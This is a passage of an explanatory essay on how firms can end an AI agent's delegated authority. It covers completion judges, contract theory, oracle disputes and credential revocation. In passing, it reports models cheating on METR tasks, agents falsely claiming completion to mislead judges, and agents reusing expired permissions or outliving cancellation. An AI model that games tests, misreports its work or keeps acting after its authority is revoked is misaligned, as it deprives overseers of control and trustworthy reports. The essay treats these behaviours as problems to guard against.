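Passing a sound test may not be enough either. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared test results with the judgement of people who know the software. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), it tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source projects. The agent passed the tests in 38 per cent of them, but none of the work that METR reviewed was ready to merge into the project, because of problems such as missing tests or documentation and poor code quality. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review changes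 that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and they would have rejected about half.

The agents might have satisfied the maintainers if they had been able to revise their work after review, as a human programmer normally can. The figures still show that a passing test is a poor point at which to end the grant, because reviewers often request changes afterwards. It is better to end it when the code is merged. The firm can suspend the agent's power to change the code while it waits for the review, and restore that power if the maintainer asks for a revision.

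### How the definition of success changes the result

Evaluators can score the same run differently because they are measuring different things. METR's *time horizon* for a model is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when it counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, and at over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A third way of scoring those runs gave about 71 hours. METR doesn't consider the figures robust, but the largest is more than 20 times the smallest, even though the model's behaviour was the same.

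Rosset and colleagues found a smaller but more ordinary difference when they scored nearly 600 runs by a GPT-5-based agent on WebVoyager, a set of web tasks. The benchmark's own judge counted 90.6 per cent as successful. The Universal Verifier judged that the agent had carried out the task well in 79.4 per cent, and that the user had got what she asked for in 71.0 per cent. An agent can carry out a task well and still not get the user what she asked for if, for example, a shop has sold out of the product.

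A firm should record whether the agent performed well separately from whether the task was completed. If the supplier had no laptops in stock, a completion signal that recorded only "the agent performed well" would close the grant as a success even though no laptops had been ordered.

Even experts' labels depend on how they define success. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench experts had marked as successful, and under their own guidelines they would have marked eight as failures. A judge's reported accuracy therefore measures how well it applies one group's definition, which may not match the firm's.

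The difference is greatest for open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did similarly on one of the two. Two projects are too few to give a failure rate. Still, a test of whether the experiments had run would probably have passed work that the people best placed to judge it rejected.

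### Asking a judge after every step

Most of these studies test a judge once, after the run is over. A system that ends a grant as soon as the task is finished has to check repeatedly during the run, and each check is another chance to wrongly judge the task finished.

Suppose a judge wrongly says "finished" only 2 per cent of the time, and a task needs 50 steps. The chance that it gets through all 50 checks without a false "finished" is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times:

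> chance of cutting off an unfinished task = 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

A judge that is right 98 per cent of the time about unfinished work would still cut off about 64 per cent of the tasks.

The obvious remedy is to wait for two "finished" verdicts in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of two false verdicts at any two consecutive steps is 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. Over 50 steps, this rule would stop about 1.9 per cent of unfinished tasks. But it also lets the agent keep its powers for at least one extra step after it finishes.

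A less accurate judge needs more than this. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted about 11 per cent of failed runs in the full set. If it made the same error at each step, independently, the results would look like this:

| Verdicts required in a row | Unfinished tasks cut off, 2% error | Unfinished tasks cut off, 11% error |
|---|---|---|
| One | 64% | 99.7% |
| Two | 1.9% | 42% |
| Three | 0.04% | 6% |

The 11 per cent error rate comes from completed runs, many of which ended with the agent claiming success, so the rate halfway through a task may well be lower. The last column shows how quickly an error rate that looks acceptable for one verdict becomes unacceptable over 50, but it is not a forecast.

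The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the judge's errors are independent. At step 21, the judge reads almost the same record as at step 20. If the agent wrote at step 20 that it had placed the order when it hadn't, the judge reads that false claim again at step 21. Suppose the judge is still wrong 2 per cent of the time overall, but after one false "finished" it has an 80 per cent chance of giving another at the next step. Acting on a single verdict then cuts off about 20 per cent of unfinished tasks. Requiring two in a row lowers that only to about 16 per cent, whereas it would be 1.9 per cent if the errors were independent.

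Running the judge again on the same evidence would leave most mistakes uncorrected. When Sun and colleagues did this with some randomness in the model's answers, only 6 to 9 per cent of verdicts changed. Combining different models helps only a little, because they tend to fail on the same hard runs. A majority vote among the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone. On 99 per cent of runs, at least one model in the pool was right, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

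A second check is more useful if it draws on different evidence from the first. For the 40 laptops, the system could require both a "finished" verdict from an AI judge and supplier-signed receipts for 40 units. An agent's false claim could mislead the judge, but it wouldn't change the receipts. Both checks could still fail if, for instance, the supplier had confirmed the wrong laptop model and the judge had only the supplier's description.

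The system can also run the judge less often. Checking after each of 50 steps is unnecessary when most of them are searches and price comparisons. If the judge runs only when a new receipt arrives or the agent reports that it has finished, there might be three checks, and a 2 per cent error rate per check would cut off about 6 per cent of unfinished tasks.

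## Who decides when completion is disputed

Even after a firm compares an AI judge's verdict with signed receipts, some people may still reject the result. Suppose the firm pays an outside installer to set up its 40 laptops. The installer rushes the job, and he and the IT manager both know it, but the log shows that every step ran. Economists call the poor quality *observable* but not *verifiable*, because both sides can see it but neither could prove it to a court.

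### Contracts about facts that nobody can prove

*Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Moore and Hart, 1988) argues that people often can't describe the possible outcomes of a deal well enough for a court to verify later which one occurred. Their contract is then incomplete, but they can partly make up for this by agreeing on a way to revise it.

Two years earlier, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart had asked who should decide matters that a contract leaves open. They called the power to decide them *residual control rights* and argued that these rights come with owning the asset concerned. Ownership should go to the party whose effort matters most but can't be put in a contract, because she will work harder if the other side can't take the gains. The survey *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* describes control, pay and career prospects as indirect incentives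 for cases where a contract can't enforce the desired behaviour directly.

A grant of authority can name the person who decides whether the task is complete instead of defining every outcome. If the budget owner's successor can declare the setup finished, nobody has to define "careful" for a court. But the installer may take less care if they expect her to reject good work to avoid paying for it.

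Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, replied that the cost of describing the future needn't prevent the best possible contract, provided the parties can estimate their possible payoffs and how likely each is. They can agree on a procedure that gives both sides a reason to reveal what they know. Suppose a good setup is worth $10,000 to the firm and a poor one $4,000. The firm and the installer agree on a fee of $8,000 for good work and $3,000 for poor work, with this procedure:

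1. The firm declares the work good or poor. If it declares it good, it pays $8,000.
2. If the firm declares it poor, the installer can accept $3,000 or challenge.
3. If he challenges, the firm pays a $6,000 fine. It can then buy the work for $7,000 or have him wipe the laptops.
4. If the firm buys, the installer receives the $7,000 and the fine. If it refuses, he gets nothing and has to pay a $6,000 fine himself. Both fines then go to a third party.

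If the work is good and the firm lies, the installer will challenge. The firm will then buy, because the work is worth more than $7,000, but it ends up $3,000 worse off, whereas honesty would have left it $2,000 better off. If the work is poor, the firm won't pay $7,000 for it, so a false challenge costs the installer $6,000. Both sides do best by telling the truth, and a court only has to check what they declared and paid.

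The procedure deals with lying but not with honest disagreement. If the IT manager sincerely thinks the work is poor and the installer sincerely thinks it is good, she declares it poor, he challenges, and she refuses to buy. Each side then pays a $6,000 fine even though both were honest. The firm and the installer might also agree to cancel the fines once they see what is happening, and if they expect to do that, the fines no longer deter anyone.

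Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, criticized the theory's foundations but called its conclusions about ownership valuable, so his criticism doesn't undermine the advice to name a decision-maker. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, saw a tension in assuming that people are rational and yet find it too costly to write future events into a contract. Klein (2013), in *Hart on Incomplete Contracts*, notes that Hart later turned to "reference points" for a new explanation, in which a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to, and someone who feels cheated does only the minimum. This explanation seems to fit most arguments about completion better, since a word like "finished" can leave both sides feeling cheated.

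### Possible judges

The firm can let the delegate decide whether the task is complete, decide for itself, or give the decision to someone else. That decision can settle whether the delegate has earned a fee, whether it keeps its powers, or both. Someone with no stake in the fee may still have a stake in whether the delegate keeps its powers.

| Judge | Who gains from a wrong verdict | What the judge can see | Cost |
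|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | The delegate, if its pay, score or powers depend on the verdict | Everything it did, but less of what happened afterwards | Almost nothing |
| Grantor | The grantor, if she can avoid a fee or get extra work | The result and her own needs | Some of her time |
| Business record | Anyone who can edit it or supplies its data | Only what somebody has entered | Low, if the record already exists |
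| Neutral certifier | Neither party should, but the certifier may favour whoever hires it | Whatever it inspects | A fee and a visit |
| Panel | Any member with a stake in the outcome | The evidence that the parties send | The most money and time |

The delegate sees the most and is usually the easiest judge to consult, but it also has the clearest reason to slant its answer. Relying on a record avoids that bias, though the record can still be wrong. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) describes a bet on whether Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts. The rules named a tracking website as the source, and the site showed more than $3 billion, but according to Protos the figure rested on the department's own false claims. The people settling the bet therefore had to choose between the source named in the rules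 and the facts.

The better judges are often too expensive. Each laptop cost $1,440, so if a certifier charged $500 to inspect the faulty one, the fee would be over a third of its price. Using a neutral certifier also doesn't guarantee that the parties will stay out of court. Mears and its landlord had left the decision about practical completion to Costplan's sole discretion, and they still ended up in the Court of Appeal.

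### Letters of credit

Exporters and importers who don't trust each other have long used banks to decide when a seller has earned payment. Most such arrangements follow UCP 600, a set of rules from the International Chamber of Commerce, and work like this:

1. The buyer asks her bank for a *letter of credit*, a promise to pay the seller if he presents certain documents, such as an invoice, a shipping document and an insurance certificate.
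2. The seller ships the goods and presents the documents before the letter expires.
3. The bank has up to five banking days to compare the documents with the letter. It doesn't inspect the goods.
4. If the documents comply, the bank pays. If they don't, it can ask the buyer to waive the discrepancies, or refuse and list them all in a single notice.

The bank pays if the papers are perfect, even if the crates contain bricks, and the buyer has to pursue the seller. It can also refuse to pay for 40 good laptops because the invoice gives the wrong model. The main exception is fraud. In *Sztejn v. J. Henry Schroder Banking Corporation*, a New York case from 1941, a buyer alleged that the seller had shipped cow hair and rubbish instead of bristles. The court allowed him to try to stop payment because, if he was right, the documents themselves were fraudulent.

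The bank doesn't have to know anything about laptops, but it has a reason to read the documents carefully, because it may not recover its money from the buyer if it pays against the wrong ones. A buyer who cares about quality can add an independent inspector's certificate to the required documents. The inspector then examines the laptops, and the bank still only checks that the certificate is there and has the right wording.

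Similarly, if the laptop agent's power to order ends when the supplier accepts the order, an argument about batteries has no effect on that power. The method depends on a well-chosen list of documents, and a careless list will produce quick, definite answers that are wrong.

### Certificates in construction

A builder can finish nearly everything and still have a door to rehang. American contracts deal with this through *substantial completion*, which resembles the practical completion in the Mears case. Under the standard conditions of the American Institute of Architects, the process runs roughly as follows:

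1. The builder decides that the client can use the building and lists the items still to finish or correct.
2. The architect inspects it. If something outside or on the list prevents use, the builder has to fix that before the architect will certify.
3. The architect issues a certificate that fixes the completion date, sets a deadline for the listed items, and divides duties such as security and insurance between client and builder.
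4. The client pays most of the money she has held back but keeps enough to cover the unfinished items.
5. The builder completes the list, and the architect inspects again before final payment.

On a $2 million building, a client who holds back 5 per cent withholds $100,000. If the unfinished items on the list would cost $10,000 to complete and the contract lets her keep one and a half times that, she releases $85,000 and keeps $15,000. The builder gets most of the withheld money but still has a reason to come back and finish the work.

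Builders don't always regard the architect as neutral, because he usually works for the client. They can take his decision to mediation, and then to arbitration or court. The builder's duties also extend beyond the architect's list, so the builder must still fix a cracked window that the architect overlooked.

A firm that copies this for an AI agent should treat the list differently, as a limit on the agent's remaining *powers*. If the successor certifies the laptop purchase and lists one faulty machine, the agent can return that machine. If somebody later finds a second fault, the successor can add it to the list in a minute. Requiring the successor to add it keeps the agent from finding itself new work.

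### Claims that stand unless challenged

Inspecting every job is expensive when most claims of completion are true. An alternative is to accept each claim unless somebody objects. Programs on a blockchain do this through an *optimistic oracle*. An oracle supplies them with facts about the outside world, which they can't observe for themselves. UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters* sets out the rules for one of the best known:

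1. A proposer makes a claim and deposits a bond.
2. Others have a set period, two hours by default, to challenge the claim.
3. If nobody does, the claim stands and the proposer gets the bond back.
4. A challenger has to deposit an equal bond. People who hold UMA's digital tokens then vote, and the losing side forfeits its bond.

In the oracle's third version, the winner receives half of the loser's bond, and UMA keeps the rest. If a winning challenger received the whole bond, a dishonest proposer who was about to be caught could challenge his own proposal and lose nothing.

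This rule determines how confident a challenger has to be. If the bond is *B* and she thinks there is a probability *p* that she will win, she gains *B*/2 with probability *p* and loses *B* otherwise. Challenging is worthwhile if:

> *p* × *B*/2 > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which means *p* > 2/3

How sure a challenger must be depends on the ratio of her stake to her possible gain, not on the size of the bond. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, uses UMA on stricter terms. According to Polymarket Guide's *Understanding the Dispute Process*, a challenger there stakes $750 to gain $250, so she must be more than 75 per cent sure to expect a profit. Someone who was 70 per cent sure that a claim was false would lose $50 on average by challenging it. A claim can therefore stand even if everyone who looked at it thought it was probably false.

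Proposers need to be much more certain, since they stake $750 for a $5 reward. If challenges succeeded against every wrong proposal and no right one, a proposer would need to be about 99.3 per cent sure to break even.

These thresholds assume that the challenger has nothing else at stake. Suppose a trader would also gain $10,000 on his bets if the challenge succeeded. He risks $750 to gain $10,250, so a 7 per cent chance of winning makes the challenge worthwhile. UMA recommends larger bonds when large sums depend on the answer, but admits that they can also keep out honest challengers who don't have the money.

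UMA reports that 99.8 per cent of requests settle without a vote. If a vote cost $2,000 in people's time, that would average only $4 a claim. But the figure measures how rarely people challenge claims, and some unchallenged claims may be false. Two hours is also a short time to challenge a claim if the only person in the office who knows about a fault has gone home. UMA suggests a day or more for things like insurance claims, which are rare, valuable and hard to assess.

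### A suit, a bitcoin sale and a peace deal

In 2025, Polymarket took bets on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. 404 Media reports that he wore a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt to a NATO summit in late June. Many news outlets called it a suit. One member of UMA's community told DL News that this settled the matter, because under the rules the outcome depended on what the media believed, not the voters.

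Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* records three disputes over whether Zelenskyy had worn a suit, and each time the voters decided that he had not. About 93 and 94 per cent of the voting power went to "no suit yet" in the first two, and 93 per cent went to "no suit" in the last. The market closed as "no" on 8 July after $242 million of trading. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit, so the decision had some precedent. Traders alleged manipulation both after an initial "yes" and after the final "no".

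The 93 per cent majority is less decisive than it sounds, because UMA penalises people who vote with the minority. A voter who thinks the outfit is a suit, but expects the others to vote that it isn't, does better by voting with them. UMA also weights votes by the number of tokens each voter holds. The Wall Street Journal's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* (May 2026) found that the ten largest wallets held over half the votes in most disputes. In nearly one dispute in five over the previous year, at least one voter had money on the outcome.

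UMA's defenders blame the complaints on traders who lost money and hadn't read the rules. One voter who bets on the disputes he judges told The Wall Street Journal that people without a stake spend "five minutes max" on research. He has a point about effort, but a judge with a bet can use his research to find arguments for his own side. Paying neutral judges for their time would be a better way to get careful research.

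Two disputes in June 2026 depended on the wording of the end condition. One was over a Polymarket bet, which Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) describes as whether the company Strategy "sells any Bitcoin by May 31". Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but didn't disclose the sale until 1 June. Polymarket added a note that confirmation after the deadline didn't count, and the market closed as "no" even though the sale had happened in time.

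A grant of authority can also be ambiguous about when it ends. If the budget owner leaves on 20 March and the personnel department records it on the 24th, her authority could end on either date. The purchasing system can act only on the recorded date, but the firm may want the earlier date to determine who pays for an order placed on the 22nd. The firm should write down both the date the system uses and the date that determines who pays.

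The other dispute, over whether the United States and Iran had agreed to a permanent peace, involved $345 million (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). Daily Tribune's *Crypto bettors divided over U.S.-Iran peace agreement* (2026) reports that one side pointed to statements about an "immediate and permanent" end to military operations. The other replied that the deal reopened the Strait of Hormuz for only 60 days and that nobody had signed anything. While the vote was open in one of these markets, over 99 per cent of the voting power had gone to "yes", according to the Turkish report *Trump'ın tek bir cümlesi Polymarket'teki 120 milyon dolarlık pazarı karıştırdı*. President Trump then called the deal a memorandum and said he would resume bombing if he didn't like it.

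The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reports that new Polymarket markets should move on 2 November to an upgraded system that can take answers from UMA, Chainlink (another oracle), and other sources. This would help with bets on prices, which an automatic feed can settle, but not with disputes over definitions, such as what counts as a suit.

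### When the delegate judges its own mandate

When token holders disagree about whether a task is over, they at least have to settle it by vote. In the two American authorisations for military force after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress left most of that judgement to the president, who was also the delegate.

The 2001 authorisation lets the president use force against those he determines planned or aided the attacks, to prevent further terrorism by them. The 2002 authorisation let him use force as he determined necessary to defend the country against the threat from Iraq and to enforce United Nations resolutions. Neither set a time limit or named an event that would end it. Preventing future attacks, like keeping an office supplied with laptops, is a goal with no last step.

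Presidents have stretched both the 2001 authorisation for military force and the 2002 Iraq authorisation. TRT World's *US Senate unanimously endorses repeal of 2002 Iraq invasion authorisation* notes that the first Trump administration cited the Iraq authorisation in 2020 to help justify killing an Iranian general, Qassim Soleimani. Saddam Hussein's government had fallen 17 years earlier. Administrations have also used the 2001 authorisation against groups affiliated with al-Qaida.

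Both houses of Congress voted in autumn 2025 to repeal the 2002 authorisation and the one for the 1991 Gulf War. The repeal stayed in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. The 2001 authorisation remains in force.

Congress can't easily end a president's open-ended authority on its own, because a repeal needs his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. The president therefore has a say in whether he keeps his power. This weakens one defense of open-ended authority, that Congress could have acted sooner. A defender could also say that an enemy might wait for a fixed end date.

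In June 2026, Congress passed a resolution directing Trump to withdraw American forces from the war with Iran. The vote was 50 to 48 in the Senate and 215 to 208 in the House (Rimmer, 2026, *Senate votes to limit Trump's Iran war powers in rare rebuke*). Supporters would have needed 66 and 282 votes to override a veto with the same turnout, but they used a kind of resolution that doesn't go to the president. The White House said the resolution therefore had no legal force, though a House Democratic aide disputed that.

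A White House official also told Rimmer that hostilities had ended with a ceasefire on 7 April, so there were none to withdraw from. The administration was resisting a limit by calling the fighting finished, whereas presidents kept their power under the 2001 authorisation by treating the job as unfinished. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers* (2026) reports that the conflict had escalated again by late July.

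Two precautions apply to a laptop order as well as to a war. A grant of authority that relies on the delegate's judgement should lapse on a set date unless the grantor renews it. Ending the grant should also never require the delegate's agreement. If a cancellation takes effect only after an AI agent acknowledges it, the agent has something like a veto, because even a crash would stop the cancellation from taking effect.

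### Proposals for agents that hire other agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, combines several of these arrangements. It describes hypothetical markets in which AI agents and people hire each other. In its framework, verification formally closes a task, releases the payment, updates the delegate's reputation and settles who is liable.

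They list four ways to verify a result. The grantor can inspect it herself or pay a trusted auditor to inspect it. For some computing tasks, the delegate can prove mathematically that it ran the right program, without revealing private data. Several agents can also check the result independently, with a reward for those who agree with the majority, but this encourages conformity, as UMA's penalty does.

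Tomašev and colleagues also want the grantor to think about verification before handing over the work. Under their rule, *contract-first decomposition*, she keeps dividing a task until she can check each part precisely. This would work for the laptop order, which splits into quotes, orders and deliveries. But the office may still not be ready after 40 correct deliveries, and splitting a job can leave nobody to judge the whole.

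When agents hire other agents, each checks the work of the agent it hired. Suppose the laptop agent hires a delivery agent, which hires a courier's agent. The delivery agent checks the courier's work and sends the laptop agent a signed statement. The laptop agent checks both the delivery and the statement. If the courier loses a box, the firm claims against whoever runs the laptop agent, who claims against whoever runs the delivery agent.

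Their procedure for disputes resembles UMA's:

1. The delegate deposits a bond before it starts, and the payment goes into escrow, where neither side can touch it.
2. When the delegate reports completion, the system presumes success unless the grantor challenges within an agreed period and deposits a matching bond.
3. An automatic procedure tries to settle the challenge.
4. If it fails, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money.

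Presuming that a task succeeded unless someone objects is risky for payment, because a grantor who is away may miss the chance to object and pay for bad work. The same presumption is much safer for ending authority, because the grantor can correct a mistake with a new grant. A firm can therefore end the agent's powers as soon as the agent claims to have finished, and withhold payment until the challenge period is over.

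Whoever runs the agent has to provide the bond. A panel of AI agents may also share the weaknesses of AI judges, especially if its members run on the same model. Tomašev and colleagues list this kind of dependence on a shared model among their security risks, along with a delegate's attempts to manipulate AI judges through its output.

The paper accepts that people will disagree about subjective work even with a precise scoring guide, and that some errors will surface after the challenge period. A late error lowers the delegate's reputation score but doesn't reopen the payment. That penalty should motivate an agent that wants more work under the same name, but an operator could start again with a new agent. The penalty also does little for a firm that finds its laptops faulty in June. The firm would do better to make the challenge period at least as long as the supplier's return period. The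 paper reports no test of the framework, so nobody yet knows how often such panels would be right.

### Authority while the dispute runs

A panel may take a week to decide whether the task is over, and the agent might try to order something on the first day. In the meantime, the firm can let the agent continue, suspend it, or allow only reversible steps.

The American Institute of Architects' contract conditions require the builder to keep working and the client to keep paying during most disputes, because a half-built roof costs both of them money. Polymarket also lets trading continue during a dispute. 杨 points out in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议* that people could therefore bet on the outcome of the Iran dispute, which gave them another reason to influence it.

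Continuing the work during a dispute is riskier if the dispute is about whether the delegate still has any authority. Suspending the work prevents further harm, but it lets anyone who can open a dispute stop the work. A supplier who lost the laptop order might object just to stop it.

As when the project register is down, the right choice depends on the step. Let *q* be the chance that the task is already over, *H* the loss if the agent acts when it is over, and *D* the cost of waiting if it isn't. Acting is better on average if *q* × *H* is less than (1 − *q*) × *D*, which means:

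> allow the step if *q* < *D* / (*D* + *H*)

Suppose the IT department wants a replacement laptop, finance thinks the purchase is over, and a week's wait would cost $500 in lost work:

| Step | Loss if the task is over | Cost of waiting if it isn't | Allow if the chance that the task is over is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a laptop that the firm can't return | $1,500 | $500 | 25% |
| Order one that it can return for $50 | $50 | $500 | 91% |

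If the two departments seem equally likely to be right, the agent should order only the returnable laptop. This supports a rule that allows reversible steps, provided somebody will reverse them in time if necessary. If the dispute outlasts the return period, the firm is left with a laptop it may not have wanted.

Tomašev and colleagues likewise use reversibility to guide the response to a failure. A delegator can automatically reassign a failed step if it is reversible, but an irreversible failure in critical work should stop the task or go to a person. They count drafting an email as reversible and sending one as irreversible. Reading is harder to classify. Looking up an order changes nothing, but once the finance chief's research agent has read unpublished accounts and passed them on, nobody can take the information back. Its access should stop as soon as someone credibly claims that the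 work is over.

The firm also has to tell its suppliers about a suspension, or apparent authority may still bind it to an order the agent places. It also needs a deadline after which the dispute ends by default, because a delegate that may continue until someone rules against it gains from every delay. For the replacement laptop, the firm could give the successor five working days to decide. If she doesn't decide by then, the agent's power to buy ends, and IT can ask her for a new grant that covers one laptop.

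## Making the ending take effect

Suppose the budget owner's successor sides with finance at 10:00 on 9 April and decides that the laptop purchase is over. The agent's power to buy should end then, but its access token lasts until 10:30. The agent also has a helper agent booking deliveries and an order for a replacement laptop waiting in a queue. The firm has to apply her decision to the token, the helper and the queued order, and it can miss something at each step.

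| Step | What happens | What can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Record the event | The successor marks the purchase as over in the register | The whole grant, if no system acts on the entry |
| Close the grant | The authorization server stops issuing and renewing tokens | The token that lasts until 10:30 |
| Tell the services | The server notifies every service that accepts the token | Permission that a service saved earlier, if the notice doesn't get through |
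| Cut off helpers | The server ends the credentials it issued under the same grant | A helper that got its credential elsewhere |
| Stop queued work | The purchasing system deletes waiting orders | An order that the supplier has already put in its own queue |

If the firm clears the queue before it closes the grant, the agent can put the order back.

The half-hour token still works after the grant is closed because many services check a token's signature and expiry themselves instead of asking the authorization server, which makes each request faster. The firm might accept an agent looking up delivery dates for another half hour, but the agent could also place many orders in that time.

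### Telling the services

Services that share a login system can notify each other when someone's access ends. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard way to deliver these notices. The sender either pushes a signed message to each receiver or holds it until the receiver requests it. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines the events, such as a session being revoked. A program still has to monitor the purchase register and send the event when the successor closes the purchase, because neither standard can detect that the firm has enough laptops.

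Successful delivery doesn't show that access has ended. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. It queues a signed message.
3. The receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver verifies and stores it.
5. Every *gateway*, the checkpoint in front of a tool, starts refusing the old authority and returns a receipt.
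6. No forbidden change gets through a gateway during a set period afterwards.

They tested this on 16 rented servers, with eight gateways guarding a file store and a database. Two receivers each forwarded messages to four gateways. When the team blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways, that receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total. With the link working, no calls got through. The results were the same in all 30 repetitions and on a second set of servers. Just under half the calls got through because the team had assigned that share to the disconnected gateways, so the figure doesn't show how often such faults occur in practice.

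In another test, an agent chose each call after seeing the result of the previous one. Over ten tasks, each run twice, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent made after a revocation reached them. When the revocation got stuck, they allowed 344 calls, which made 145 changes.

The sender sees the same thing whether a stored message reaches every gateway or none, so it needs receipts from the gateways. Even those may not be enough. In eight test cases, a rule that treated storage as completion gave seven false assurances, and a rule that relied on gateway receipts gave five. The full check, which also looks for actual changes, gave none. But it covers only a fixed list of gateways and calls over a limited period, so it would miss an unlisted gateway.

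The purchasing system could show the purchase as "closing" until every gateway has replied, and ask a person to chase any that haven't.

### Cutting off helper agents

A helper's credential can outlast its parent's. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft that expired on 27 September, would let an agent pass on only narrower authority than its own and would require a helper's credential to expire no later than its parent's.

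If the laptop agent's credential runs until 30 April, its helper's can run until then too. So when the firm ends the laptop agent's authority on 9 April, the helper's credential may remain valid for another three weeks. To prevent this, either each service has to check the laptop agent's status whenever the helper makes a request, or the server has to keep a list of helpers to cut off. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes revocation that cascades to helpers as largely unaddressed.

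Cutting off every helper can also stop work the firm wants. The delivery helper might be arranging furniture for marketing under a separate grant. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes letting a job continue if another current grant is enough to authorise it. The system has to make a fresh decision under that grant and record the switch. The job itself must stay the same, so the helper can't keep buying laptops by labelling them "furniture". If the job needed permission from both departments, losing either one ends it.

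### Why a confirmed stop may not be one

The supplier may use its own agent to process orders. When the laptop agent sends that agent a cancellation, the reply may mean only that the request was received. *Airlock* (2026) quotes two protocols on this. Agent2Agent, which lets agents pass tasks to each other, provides for an attempt at cancellation, "but success is not guaranteed". Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, the receiver "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

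That is a reasonable design, because a remote service can't be guaranteed to stop a payment that has already gone through. The software that runs the firm's own agent may not stop cleanly either. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found that actions could still take effect after agent frameworks reported a cancellation or timeout.

Revoking a token or stopping a program doesn't fully establish that the delegated work has ended, either. Revoking a token doesn't cancel an order that the supplier has already accepted and will process without checking the token again. A stopped program might have left a scheduled job that runs tomorrow.

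Zhu and Wang describe a case in which all three kinds of evidence are present and the action still happens. Applied to the laptop purchase, the agent reserves a laptop and sends the supplier a message to complete the purchase, which enters the supplier's queue. The firm then receives a reply saying the cancellation succeeded, revokes the token and sees the agent's program exit. An hour later, a worker program at the supplier takes the message from the queue and turns the reservation into an order.

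To rule this out, they define *root-scoped quiescence*, which concerns a single grant that has ended. It means that nothing can use that grant for a new protected action, and that the system has accounted for everything accepted earlier under it that was still open. Their procedure works like this:

1. A permanent record marks the grant as ended and prevents anyone from issuing new authority under it.
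2. Every service that can carry out an action installs a *fence*, a check that rejects any later action relying on the ended grant.
3. Each service reports what it accepted before its fence and what work it passed to others.
4. A verifier matches every transfer with a record that the recipient accepted it, rejected it or let it expire.

The last step is necessary because two services can both correctly report that they have no work left while a message is still in transit between them.

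The verifier then gives one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the evidence is complete and nothing can still use the grant. "Not quiescent" means the verifier has found work that can still use it. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory, and waiting longer doesn't change this to "quiescent". As with an "unknown" condition, the firm has to decide what to do in the meantime. It could keep the supplier's account blocked, for example.

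Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases, and all 17 matched the outcomes they had registered. A job already scheduled still took effect in two cases with only a cancellation and in one where they ended the grant but installed no fence. In two cases where they ended the grant and installed a fence, the fence stopped the job. It also held in two further cases involving a restart and an out-of-date process. A separately written checker agreed on all 17 cases and rejected 44 records that the team had altered to break the rules.

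These tests used simulated services on local software, so they show that the program follows its design but not how it would perform with a real supplier. If a supplier offers no fence and no way to inspect its queue, the verdict could stay "indeterminate" permanently. Zhu and Wang also make no claim about whether the business task is complete. The verdict could be "quiescent" with only 38 laptops delivered, because it concerns what the old grant can still do. A "quiescent" verdict also doesn't reverse anything the agent did before the fences were in place.

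### Checking authority at the last moment

Much of the difficulty comes from the gap between permission and action. Igor Santos-Grueiro of the International University of La Rioja studied this gap in three papers in 2026.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor that gives a coding agent temporary access for one part of its job. For example, the agent may edit a second file until the tests pass. PORTICO then removes that option from what the agent can see and rejects any attempt to reuse the old permission. Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. Both completed the tasks equally well, but PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse access after it had ended, while the other system allowed all ten.

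The comparison is clean but small, and it depends on someone having written down the right closing event. PORTICO also handles one request at a time. If several ran at once, a request allowed just before the closure could finish afterwards, unless the system checked again immediately before the action.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes *commit-time authorization*, which requires the service to check authority in the same indivisible step that makes a change permanent. The rule also requires one complete justification for the exact action, including a live grant, up-to-date facts and any earlier steps the action depends on.

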